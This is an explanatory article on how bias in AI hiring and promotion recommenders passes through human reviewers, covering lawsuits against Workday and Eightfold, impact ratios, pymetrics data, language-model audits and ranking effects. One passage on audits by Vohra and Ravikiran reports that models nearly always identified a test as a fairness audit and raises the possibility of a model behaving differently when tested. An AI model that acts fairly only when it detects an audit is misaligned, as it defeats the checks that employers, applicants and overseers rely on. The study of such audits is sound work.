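# How bias in AI recommendations carries over into human hiring and promotion decisions

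## How a biased recommendation reaches a human decision

Many employers use software to sort job applicants, and some also use it to assess employees who want a promotion. The software gives each person a score, rank or label based on a CV, questionnaire or recorded interview, and a recruiter or manager then decides who goes forward. Employers use it partly because they receive so many applications. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey of the field by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), reports that the average job posting draws more than 100 candidates and cites a count of more than 250 AI tools for personnel work on the market. Such software can be biased, meaning that it rates members of one group lower than equally suitable members of another. Employers often rely on the recruiter or manager to catch this.

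A hypothetical 54-year-old bookkeeper applies for a payroll job along with 139 other people. The employer's software compares the skills in her CV with those in the advert. She describes her experience in the terms that were standard when she trained, and the software fails to match them to the newer terms in the advert, so it labels her "low". The recruiter sees the label, glances at her CV and turns her down. If the same thing happens to other applicants of her generation, the employer rejects older people at a higher rate, even though nobody chose that result and a person made every decision.

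Workday, a large vendor of personnel software, has a feature that rates an applicant's match to a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Derek Mobley is suing Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability, alleging that companies using its platform turned him down more than 100 times. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let other applicants aged 40 and over join his age claim. The judge reasoned that a person labelled "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if the software cannot reject anyone by itself. Workday's reply, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), is that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject. Much of the dispute is about what happens between the label and the rejection. The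 applicants have so far proven none of their claims, as Strydom (2026) stresses in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*.

### From application to offer

Hiring procedures differ a good deal between employers. A typical one with AI in it runs roughly like this:

| Step | What the AI contributes | Where a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Extracts skills and work history from the CV, or transcribes a recorded interview | The employer writes the advert, sets the criteria and switches AI features on or off |
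| Score or rank | Gives each applicant a number, a label or a place in a list | Staff can test scores across all applicants, if they have the data |
| Shortlist | Puts some applicants at the top, or removes those below a cut-off | A recruiter can move the cut-off or read below it |
| Human review | Displays its result beside the application | The recruiter can accept the result or depart from it |
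| Interview | May suggest questions or score the answers | Interviewers form their own view of the people who got this far |
| Offer | May estimate what pay a candidate would accept | A manager approves the hire and the terms |

Promotion follows much the same path, with performance records used alongside or instead of the CV. Fabris and colleagues include promotion in the hiring pipeline, in a final stage they call evaluation, because employers feed data about current staff back into the tools that select new staff.

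Software goes through several steps to produce the score a recruiter sees. The *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) from the American Civil Liberties Union, a US civil rights organisation, describes these steps for video interviews on a platform from the vendor HireVue. One program turns the applicant's speech into text, another interprets the text, and a third step scores the answers against a list of competencies. If the first program transcribes a deaf applicant's speech incorrectly, the later steps use the wrong words, and someone who sees only the final score cannot tell that this happened.

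A *recommender* is an AI system that scores, ranks, shortlists or describes candidates for a person who then decides. The *reviewer* is the recruiter or manager who sees its output and makes or approves the decision. The arrangement is *human-in-the-loop* if the reviewer can accept, change or reject the output before it takes effect. An *override* is a decision that departs from the recommendation. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough.

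The remaining terms describe outcomes. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and the recommender shortlists 15 of the women and 35 of the men. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its candidates who pass a given stage, here 15% for women and 35% for men. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, so the ratio for women is 15/35, or 0.43. US guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, which is known as the four-fifths rule. *Adverse impact* means a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it, so the bookkeeper's employer could produce it even if none of its recruiters cared about age.

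An impact ratio compares groups' results but doesn't show why they differ, and when the groups are small, one decision can change it a lot. If a firm interviews 2 of 10 women and 3 of 10 men, the ratio is 0.67, well under the threshold. Interviewing one more woman would raise it to 1.

### Why people expect review to help

The case for having a person review the software's recommendations is sensible. A recruiter can know things that the software has no field for, such as that a two-year gap was parental leave, or that a modest job title at one firm covers a lot of responsibility. A named person also has to answer for the decision and may take more care because of it. Review also happens before the rejection goes out, so somebody can still object. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own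 institutions, describes the period before an output takes effect as the critical window for preventing harm. Some laws now require this kind of oversight.

A reviewer needs a lot to do the job. The EDPS lists four conditions, taken from Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the role. For hiring, a slightly different list is more useful: the reviewer must be able to see the problem, have time to look into it, have the authority to act on it, and judge candidates by a better standard than the recommender's.

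Reviewers have trouble noticing bias because they usually see one candidate at a time, and "low" beside a bookkeeper's name looks like information about that bookkeeper. An explanation from the software does not reliably help. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. The clinicians chose less accurately when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

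At two minutes each, the 140 applications for the payroll job would take a recruiter four hours and forty minutes to review. An employer that could spare those hours for every vacancy would have less reason to buy a recommender. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in a 1983 essay on industrial automation, which the EDPS quotes at length. A firm installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly.

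The clearest example concerning authority in the EDPS paper comes from job centres in Poland, where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories between 2014 and 2019. The categories determined how much support people got. Advisers had the formal power to change a category, so the system nominally had a human in the loop. But they also had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to use that power, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above.

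People can also spot an error and still be unable to fix it. The ACLU complaint is on behalf of D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who did seasonal tax work for the software company Intuit. According to the complaint, an automated measure of how closely she followed her phone script gave her a low score in her first year. She and her manager worked out that the software was mishearing her deaf accent. People hope a human will supply this kind of context, but her supervisors told her they could not make the measure more accurate, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat.

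In 2024, after several years of bonuses and a promotion, D.K. applied to become a seasonal manager at Intuit, encouraged by her own manager, who was on the hiring team. Intuit had her complete a HireVue video interview, rejected her, and later sent feedback advising her to "practice active listening". Her lawyers infer from this that the software gave her a low score. The complaint contains no score and does not establish that anyone on the hiring team saw one, so it doesn't show whether a recommendation influenced the decision. The case does suggest that correctly identifying a problem with one tool may help little when a different tool comes into use.

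A reviewer who overrides a biased recommender improves the decision only if the reviewer's own choice is fairer than the software's, which is not guaranteed. Fabris and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers sent employers applications that were identical except for signs of the applicant's race, and employers were less likely to contact the black applicants. They also describe how stereotypes can affect managers' ratings of women and black employees. A reviewer may therefore replace the software's bias with their own, or add to it.

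### Three routes from the recommendation to the outcome

A recommender can affect who gets a job by removing applicants before anyone reviews them. The *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint* of January 2026 alleges that employers using Eightfold's applicant-ranking software typically review only the highly ranked applicants and often discard the rest unseen. Eightfold denies the allegations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law*. If an application is discarded unseen, careful review of the remaining ones doesn't help that applicant.

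A recommender can also change a reviewer's mind about the people they do see. The EDPS gives an example from medicine, where right and wrong answers are easier to establish than in hiring. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced ones. Hiring experiments have also found people copying a biased AI's preferences. In such cases the reviewer has all the evidence needed to reach a different answer, and might have reached it without the AI.

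Finally, today's decisions affect later ones. Hughes, Konnikov and colleagues (2025) observe in *Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring and organizational inequalities* that people whom an employer does not hire cannot earn a good appraisal or a promotion there, and argue that the effects on careers and income can accumulate. These decisions can also change the software's training data. Fabris and colleagues give the example of tenure, or how long an employee stays, which vendors often build recommenders to predict. If biased appraisals push some employees out early, their short tenure goes into the data, and the next recommender may learn to predict short tenure for people like them.

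### Measuring how much bias gets through

To compare experiments that use different tools and tasks, it helps to have one number for how far reviewers move towards the AI. The number used here is *pass-through*. It is this reference's own arithmetic and not an established statistic:

pass-through = (assisted result − unaided human result) ÷ (AI result − unaided human result)

At a hypothetical employer, reviewers working without AI fill 50% of shortlist places with women. The AI alone would fill 30% with women, and reviewers who see its recommendations fill 34%. The AI's result is 20 percentage points below the unaided result and the assisted result is 16 points below it, so pass-through is 16/20, or 0.8. This means the reviewers moved 80% of the way from their unaided result to the AI's. A value of 1 would mean that the assisted result matched the AI's, and 0 would mean that the AI had no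 net effect.

Pass-through depends somewhat on the kind of outcome used to calculate it. If the applicants were 100 women and 100 men, the same three shortlists have impact ratios of 1, 0.43 and 0.52, which give a pass-through of 0.85. Comparisons between studies are safest when both use the same kind of outcome.

Pass-through can fall below 0 or above 1. If the assisted reviewers had shortlisted 54% women, it would be −0.2, meaning they moved in the opposite direction from the AI's recommendations, perhaps because they suspected bias and overcorrected. If they had shortlisted 26%, it would be 1.2, meaning their shortlist was more lopsided than the AI's recommendations. That could happen if reviewers accepted the AI's advice when it favoured men and overrode it when it favoured women.

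High pass-through can be good. Suppose unaided reviewers shortlist 30% women from an evenly qualified pool, the AI 50%, and assisted reviewers 46%. Pass-through is again 0.8, but this time the reviewers adopted most of the AI's improvement. The formula measures how much the AI influences reviewers, and whether that influence is good depends on the rates at which the AI and the unaided reviewers shortlist women.

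Outside a laboratory, the hardest part is often finding out what people would have decided without the recommender, since an employer that uses it for every vacancy has no unaided decisions to compare. In the Workday case, according to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Comparing employers with and without the feature is the right approach, but statements from people suing over their rejections can't supply a selection rate for either group. By Workday's own account, the data the plaintiffs obtained also does not include ages.

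Pass-through is also undefined or unreliable when the reviewers and the AI would separately shortlist similar shares of women. If both would shortlist 50% women, the formula divides by zero. If the AI would shortlist 48% and the reviewers 50%, replacing one woman with a man on a 50-person shortlist changes pass-through by 1.0, compared with 0.1 in the original example. Pass-through can also miss changes in which women are shortlisted. If an AI that prefers younger women and reviewers who prefer older women would both shortlist 50% women, the AI could change which women get interviews without changing the total. In cases like these, it is better to look at the three raw results and at who was on each list.

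## Bias in hiring recommendations and why one reviewer cannot see it

The damage a recommender can do through a reviewer depends on how biased the recommender is, and that varies a lot between tools.

### Where the bias comes from

A recommender can pick up bias from the past decisions it learns from. The standard example is an experimental Amazon tool that the press reported on in 2018, after the company had abandoned it. Amazon had trained it on ten years of its own CVs. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) recounts that the tool gave lower scores to CVs containing the word "women's" and to graduates of two all-women colleges. This can happen without anyone programming a rule about sex. If a company has mostly hired men, the recommender will treat words that rarely appear on past hires' CVs as signs of a weak candidate.

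Deleting names and the sex field doesn't solve this, because other details, called proxies, carry some of the same information. Webster's examples include postcode, university and use of language. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how much proxies reveal in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They made 100 CVs without names for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people there associate with men or women of four ethnic groups. AI models could infer ethnicity and gender from these additions with scores above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Languages alone were enough to infer ethnicity. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.97 with all the details and 0.13 when the languages were removed along with other details. When 18 models then judged the CVs, they tended to favour those with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, although the work history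 was identical. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped details, so many real CVs will reveal less.

The models in that experiment were large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An employer can use one to score CVs without giving it any hiring records. The model has already learned from large amounts of text which names, hobbies and jobs tend to appear together, and that text contains many stereotypes. Developers then train the model further, partly to stop it discriminating. It is hard to predict how the two stages of training will together affect a particular applicant.

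### Four million real recommendations

Most evidence on recommenders comes from made-up applicants, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of real ones. Its data come from pymetrics, a vendor that screened applicants for 156 employers, and cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022.

The pymetrics models scored applicants on their results in 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. They were not language models and didn't read CVs. For each client, pymetrics took the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role and trained a model to distinguish those employees from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". About 42% of applications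 got that result. Bommasani and colleagues treat it as a rejection, since the average position drew 2,404 applications and nobody could have read them all, but they had no data on what the employers did next.

This looks like a favourable case for fairness. The games contain no names or colleges, and pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each model. The pooled results do look acceptable, with every impact ratio above 0.8:

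| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Average impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.87 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.84 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.92 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 0.96 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |

(The ratios average over positions, and no group came first everywhere, which is why even the White ratio is below 1. Dividing the pooled selection rates directly gives 0.90 for Black applicants.)

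The last column shows a different result. US guidance applies the four-fifths rule job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues separately tested each position that had enough data. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. Without that correction, the share of positions showing adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 10.6% to 17.6%.

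The affected positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives 26% as the share of applicants, but in the paper it is the share of applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, they would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants.

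Pooling selection rates across jobs can hide bias because a gap in one job can offset an opposite gap in another. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for a warehouse job, and another 100 of each apply for a finance job. The recommender selects 60 Black and 50 White applicants for the warehouse job, and 30 Black and 50 White applicants for the finance job. The pooled selection rates are 45% for Black applicants and 50% for White applicants. Their ratio is 0.9, which looks acceptable, but the ratio for the finance job alone is 0.6.

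About 60% of applicants didn't state their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the people and positions affected. That seems right for the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who stated their race differ from those who didn't. The researchers also couldn't measure how good the applicants were or how well the games predicted job performance, so the data show unequal recommendations at many positions but not how much of the inequality a better test would have removed.

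### Rejection from every position

A single employer can't see what happens to its rejected applicants elsewhere. The pymetrics data can show those outcomes because each person keeps the same ID across employers. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got "do not recommend" every time. Among people who applied to exactly ten, the figure was 4%, but that is only about 20 of 522 people.

Some people will fail everywhere by chance. Pass rates were around 50%, and if each result were an independent coin toss, about 6% of people would fail four times out of four and 0.1% would fail ten out of ten. Bommasani and colleagues did this calculation with each position's actual pass rate and found that, for every number of applications, more people were rejected from all of them than chance predicts. One reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days. Another is that 42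 of its models served more than one employer, so an applicant could get the same score twice while believing that two companies had assessed them separately.

However, some applicants are better than others, and this alone would make results similar across employers. Bommasani and colleagues try to address this with an earlier experiment, in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. Rejections in that experiment closely matched the independent baseline. But the comparison is weaker than it appears, because the economists designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, so there was little reason for the same ones to fail everywhere. Real applicants differ, and those differences may account for an unknown part of the excess in the pymetrics data.

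The researchers also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, including models for jobs they had not applied for. All 939 people with usable results got at least one recommendation, and the least successful got 52. But nobody applies for 495 jobs, and when the researchers restricted the simulation to jobs that similar applicants had applied for, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

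Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, are sceptical of the usual objection to many employers sharing an algorithm. They point out that sharing an algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If three candidates apply to two firms that each hire one person using the same ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and one person is left without a job. One person would also be left without a job if the firms used different rankings, although sharing affects who that is.

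They apply similar reasoning to groups. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, sharing one algorithm guarantees that the group it puts there loses out. If no algorithm is that extreme, sharing one guarantees that no whole group is shut out, whereas a mixture could still shut one out by accident. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and fix when there is only one algorithm to check.

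The point about the number of jobs seems correct, so shared screening need not leave more people unemployed. The argument is strongest for rankings, where the next firm moves down the list. The pymetrics models instead used a fixed cut-off, and a person who falls below it because of an error can be screened out by one employer after another. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing a screen is of little use to someone who doesn't then get the job. But a recruiter who looked at the application might have noticed the error and hired that person instead of someone else. Shared screening can remove this chance at many employers at once.

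### What audits of language models find

Researchers usually audit a language model by giving it the same CV under different names and comparing the answers. The results of the audits from 2025 and 2026 differ on which candidates the models disadvantage.

In the largest comparison across models, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for about 6,000 real US job adverts. The applicants came in 24,024 pairs, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, called back applicants with White names 2.1 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results aren't significant after correction for multiple tests. Similarly, the 2023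 model favoured men and most later ones favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected for the old bias, which fits the results, but they didn't test this explanation.

The direction of the bias also depends on what the employer asks the model to do. In *FAIRE*, a smaller audit by Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o mini ranked women above men, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the reverse. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o mini, to estimate salaries, and all five gave men more, by 1.0% to 2.8%. An employer that used GPT-4o mini to rank applicants and then to suggest pay might therefore favour women at the first step and men at the second. Part of the pay gap comes from wording, because Keita and colleagues also described the men in more stereotypically male terms, such as "technical" rather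 than "understanding". Where they could detect a separate effect of the name, title and pronouns, it made up between a third and three fifths of the gap.

Bias also depends on the details of the job. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found little bias when simple prompts told models not to discriminate. Keeping those instructions but adding realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12% in favour of Black and female candidates. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) made models choose between equally qualified people and found that White men generally came last. For a sales job that required German, the gaps shrank or reversed. GPT-5 showed almost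 no gap.

Some recent models may have no meaningful bias based on names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after statistical correction. The advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any demographic effect they measured. However, when asked the purpose of an obvious audit, the models nearly always identified it as a fairness test. A model that behaves differently when tested could appear unbiased in an audit but still be biased in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran partly addressed this by disguising some of the comparisons, and those showed no significant gaps either. But names were their only signal of race and gender, so their result doesn't rule out bias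 from the languages and hobbies that Tan and colleagues tested.

All these audits used general-purpose models and researchers' own prompts, and most used invented applicants, so they don't show how a particular employer's product treats its applicants. They do give good reason not to assume that the bias always runs against the groups that employers have historically discriminated against. A reviewer who always rates applicants from those groups higher to compensate could make some recommendations worse.

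A tool can also look fair because it is bad at judging applicants, so a fairness test needs a competence test alongside it. If a tool gave all 140 applicants for a payroll job 70 out of 100, every group would get the same average score and the employer would learn nothing. Webster tested eight AI platforms for this with CVs that didn't match the job and CVs with manipulated keywords. Several of the models that had seemed relatively unbiased couldn't tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience. Castleman and colleagues gave models pairs of CVs in which one candidate was better by a single qualification. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate about 90% of the time and GPT-4o mini about 55%. Most of the failures were refusals to choose.

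Some unequal treatment is unrelated to the groups that audits normally compare. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine models score them. Letters from small models that run on an applicant's own laptop scored lowest. In the most unfavourable combination, about 2 of 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones only because of which model wrote their letter. An impact ratio by race or sex wouldn't detect this.

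### What the reviewer would need to notice it

Even the clearest bias in these audits can't be seen in a single case. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of the pairs that Gao and colleagues tested. Only the White-named applicant got a callback in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named applicant did in 443. The researchers could see the bias because they compared the answers within every pair. A recruiter can't make that comparison because a real applicant has no copy with a different name.

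The software's stated reasons can also hide the bias. When Karvonen and Marks had models write out their reasoning before deciding, the biased decisions came with neutral-sounding justifications. Castleman and colleagues found some justifications that were untrue, such as a preference for one CV's "better formatting" when the two had similar formatting. A recruiter with both CVs open might notice that. But if the stated reason is that a candidate lacks leadership experience, and the CV is a bit thin on leadership, the recruiter would see no error.

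Discrimination is easier to see across a whole population, as the legal article *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) points out. How large does the population have to be? Suppose a recommender selects 50% of one group and 40% of another, which puts the impact ratio exactly at the 0.8 threshold. An analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), and will accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The standard formula for the number of candidates needed in each group is:

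n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 390

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 0.45 is the average of the two selection rates. So the analyst needs about 390 candidates per group, or 780 in total. The payroll job had 140 applicants. If each group had 70, someone who recorded every result and ran the test would detect the gap only about one time in five. A recruiter who reads applications one by one without keeping count will presumably do worse.

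The number of candidates needed to detect a gap depends heavily on its size. If the rates were 50% and 20%, the analyst would need only 39 candidates per group, and an attentive recruiter on a busy vacancy could plausibly notice that something was wrong. If they were 50% and 48%, close to the gap that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the analyst would need about 9,800 per group. Uneven groups also increase the total needed. When one applicant in ten belongs to the group with the 40% rate, the analyst needs roughly 2,160 applicants to get enough people from that group.

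These numbers also understate the difficulty for a recruiter, who may not know which group each applicant belongs to. Checking whether differences in experience or qualifications explain the gap takes more data. A recruiter who opens only the recommended applications also has no rejected ones to compare them with.

Employers and vendors are much better able to detect bias than a single reviewer. A firm that fills the same role many times can combine the results for that role, though mixing in other jobs can hide the pattern again. The average pymetrics position had 2,404 applications, which is often enough to find a large gap between racial groups if applicants have stated their race. But those records sat in the vendor's database, and each recruiter saw only a small part of them.

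## Candidates the reviewer never sees

If the recommender has already removed more people from one group than from another, the employer will select the groups at different rates even if the reviewer treats the remaining candidates fairly.

### How impact ratios multiply

A group's final selection rate is the product of two other rates:

final selection rate = share of the group that reaches the reviewer × share of those people whom the reviewer chooses

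Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to a large employer. The recommender forwards 500 from A and 400 from B, an impact ratio of 0.8. An even-handed reviewer then picks 10% of each group's forwarded candidates, so the employer ends up with 50 people from A and 40 from B. Impact ratios multiply across stages, as selection rates do, so the ratio stays at 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If the reviewer leans slightly towards A and picks 10% of its forwarded candidates but only 9% of B's, B gets 36 places and the ratio falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

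To bring the ratio back to 1, the reviewer would have to pick 10% of the people forwarded from A and 12.5% of those forwarded from B. Whether an employer may lawfully aim for that is a separate question, but a reviewer who sees only the 900 forwarded applications cannot know that different rates are needed.

In the first version of this example, pass-through is 1. The reviewer would have produced a ratio of 1 if given all 2,000 applications. The recommender produced a ratio of 0.8, and so did the two together. So a pass-through of 1 doesn't show that anyone trusted the recommender too much.

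Impact ratios continue to multiply through every later stage. If a screening tool, a recruiter and an interview panel each have an impact ratio of 0.9 against the same group, each passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process has a ratio of 0.73 and fails.

### Filters, cut-offs and stopping early

Some tools filter on a requirement, such as a licence, and others use a score cut-off, like the one that gave about 42% of applications in the pymetrics data a "do not recommend". The first cut is usually the largest. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) covers 799,108 applicants and 3,608 job postings at eight US technology companies. The average posting drew 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed the initial screening, 7 passed the first interview and 2 received offers. So roughly 85% of applicants were out before anyone interviewed them.

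Nobody seems to have published a count of how often recruiters go back to the people a tool has put aside, though some recruiters do search by hand after getting an AI's list. The closest evidence comes from *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023), which draws on work with the personnel department of a large European company. The department's staff aimed to spend one minute on each candidate and mainly looked for people who met a set of minimum requirements. Sometimes they went through the whole pool, and sometimes they searched only part of it.

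A partial search can exclude people without any software rejecting them. Suppose half of the 140 applicants for a payroll job meet the requirements, and the recruiter wants to interview ten people. A recruiter who stops at the tenth suitable applicant will read about 20 applications, and the other 120 or so applicants will lose their chance because of their place in the list. At the European company, staff chose the order themselves from the fields their software offered, which included last name. With a recommender, the order depends on the score, so any bias in the score also affects which applications the recruiter reads.

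Alvarez and colleagues also simulated a reviewer who gets tired and becomes less consistent further down the pile. This reviewer could meet a quota for the protected group and still treat similar candidates differently depending on their place in the pile, which an impact ratio wouldn't show.

### How far down a ranked list recruiters read

If a reviewer stops reading partway down a ranked list, that point becomes a cut-off, even though the list has no formal one. Suppose a search returns 40 women and 60 men, with 8 women and 17 men among the first 25. A recruiter who reads only those 25 profiles sees 20% of the women and 28% of the men, a ratio of 0.71, before choosing anyone.

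*Searching for talent* (Russell-Rose and Chamberlain) reports a 2015 survey of 64 recruitment professionals about how they search for candidates. The median recruiter reported examining 30 results per query. Half said they finish a search task when they find a specific result. 28% said they start with the first result on the list, and 56% start with whichever looks most relevant. These numbers are rough. At the reported medians of five queries per task and five minutes per result, examining 30 results per query would take more than twelve hours, yet the median task took three hours. Medians from different questions needn't fit together, but the gap suggests that recruiters gave many of those results little more than a glance. The survey is also old, and recruiters searching for candidates may behave differently from recruiters sorting applications.

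Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of rank more directly in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*. In their experiment, 142 online workers in Europe shortlisted fictional candidates for ten jobs. Each participant saw lists of either 10 or 20 profiles and had to pick either one or three people from each. If rank had no effect, half the picks would have come from the bottom half of the list.

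For jobs with a wide range of candidates, such as project manager, only 18% of picks came from the bottom half of the list. Much of that may be sensible, since the stronger candidates tended to be higher up. Jobs such as driver or warehouse specialist are a better test, because the researchers had designed all the candidates for them to be about equally suitable. For these jobs, 31% of picks came from the bottom half, so rank still seems to have mattered a good deal. Showing full profiles instead of summaries that participants had to click open raised the share of bottom-half picks from 22% to 27%. Telling participants that an AI had selected the candidates made no significant difference.

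The researchers also changed which group the list favoured. Half of the candidates had European names and half had names from countries such as Nigeria, Turkey or Bangladesh, and the two halves were designed to be equally suitable. In one ordering, each place had an 80% chance of going to a European candidate, and in another a 20% chance. Converted into impact ratios, the average results for non-European candidates were about 0.78 when the list favoured Europeans and 0.99 when it favoured non-Europeans. In the conditions where participants stuck most closely to the top of the list, the first ratio fell to about 0.59, while the second stayed at about 0.98. Putting non-European candidates first therefore brought them level with Europeans but not ahead. In the conditions where rank mattered least, both orderings gave nearly equal results.

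A third ordering ranked people by suitability, as rated by other online workers who couldn't see names, employers or universities. It produced a ratio of about 0.88. Vocabulary may be part of the reason. The researchers gave recent migrants less common terms for the same kinds of experience, and the raters scored them 3.04 out of 5, compared with 3.28 for long-term residents with non-European names. Something similar happened to the bookkeeper whose CV used older terms than the advert, but here human raters made the mistake and the ranking passed it on to the people shortlisting.

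Because online workers aren't recruiters and lists of 10 or 20 are short, Fabris and colleagues also interviewed 12 people with recruiting experience. Most read lists from the top down. Four said neither rank nor demographics would affect their choice, and one of these insisted on going through every profile. Another interviewee thought "the first person you see that fits the requirements" would do, especially under time pressure.

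If recruiters read about 30 results, they see little beyond the first page of a search, and on at least one large platform that page appears to be the most skewed. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues ran searches on the tool that recruiters use to find people on LinkedIn, which shows 25 candidates per page. In searches based on real job adverts, women's share of the first page was below their share of the full results in nearly every case. By the third or fourth page, the difference had almost gone. Women were also about 7 percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the first 25 and first 50 places from one day to the next.

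The auditors inferred gender from first names and used a basic account that shows only part of LinkedIn's membership, so the figures may differ for a large employer. They also didn't measure how far down the search results anyone reads.

LinkedIn's search first retrieves profiles that match the query, then ranks them by how well they seem to fit and how likely they are to reply. In 2019 LinkedIn described a correction that keeps each gender's share of the ranked list, at every point, close to its share of the profiles retrieved. Even if that correction worked perfectly, it couldn't help anyone whose profile the search hadn't retrieved.

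### When a good reviewer closes part of the gap

The multiplication formula is always true, but an even-handed reviewer won't necessarily pick the same percentage of each group. If the recommender held group B to a higher bar, the members of B who got through are stronger on average than those of A, so a reviewer who judges merit well should choose a higher percentage of them.

Suppose the two groups of 1,000 applicants in the earlier example are equally good, and the recommender measures merit correctly except that it deducts a fixed amount from everyone in B. It forwards the best 500 people from A but only the best 400 from B. The 100 people it wrongly leaves out of B are weaker than the 400 it forwards. A reviewer with perfect judgement who wants the best 100 people overall will choose 50 from each group, because the top 50 in B were good enough to get through despite the deduction. The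 reviewer therefore selects 10% of the people forwarded from A and 12.5% of those from B, which is the full repair described earlier, without knowing there was a problem.

Real reviewers are less accurate, and they may make the same mistakes as the recommender. The table shows the results for different reviewers if merit follows a bell curve in both groups. Under that assumption, the deduction is about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement).

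| Reviewer | Chosen from A (500 forwarded) | Chosen from B (400 forwarded) | Final impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges merit perfectly | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Is fair, but agrees only moderately with the recommender about merit (correlation 0.43) | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |
| Picks the same percentage of each group | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Uses the recommender's scores, including the deduction | 50 | 29 | 0.58 |

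A final reviewer who applies the same fixed deduction to a group's scores again, with a higher cutoff, leaves a wider gap between groups than one who picks at random from the remaining candidates. Very high scores are rare, so the same deduction excludes a larger share of the group as the cutoff rises.

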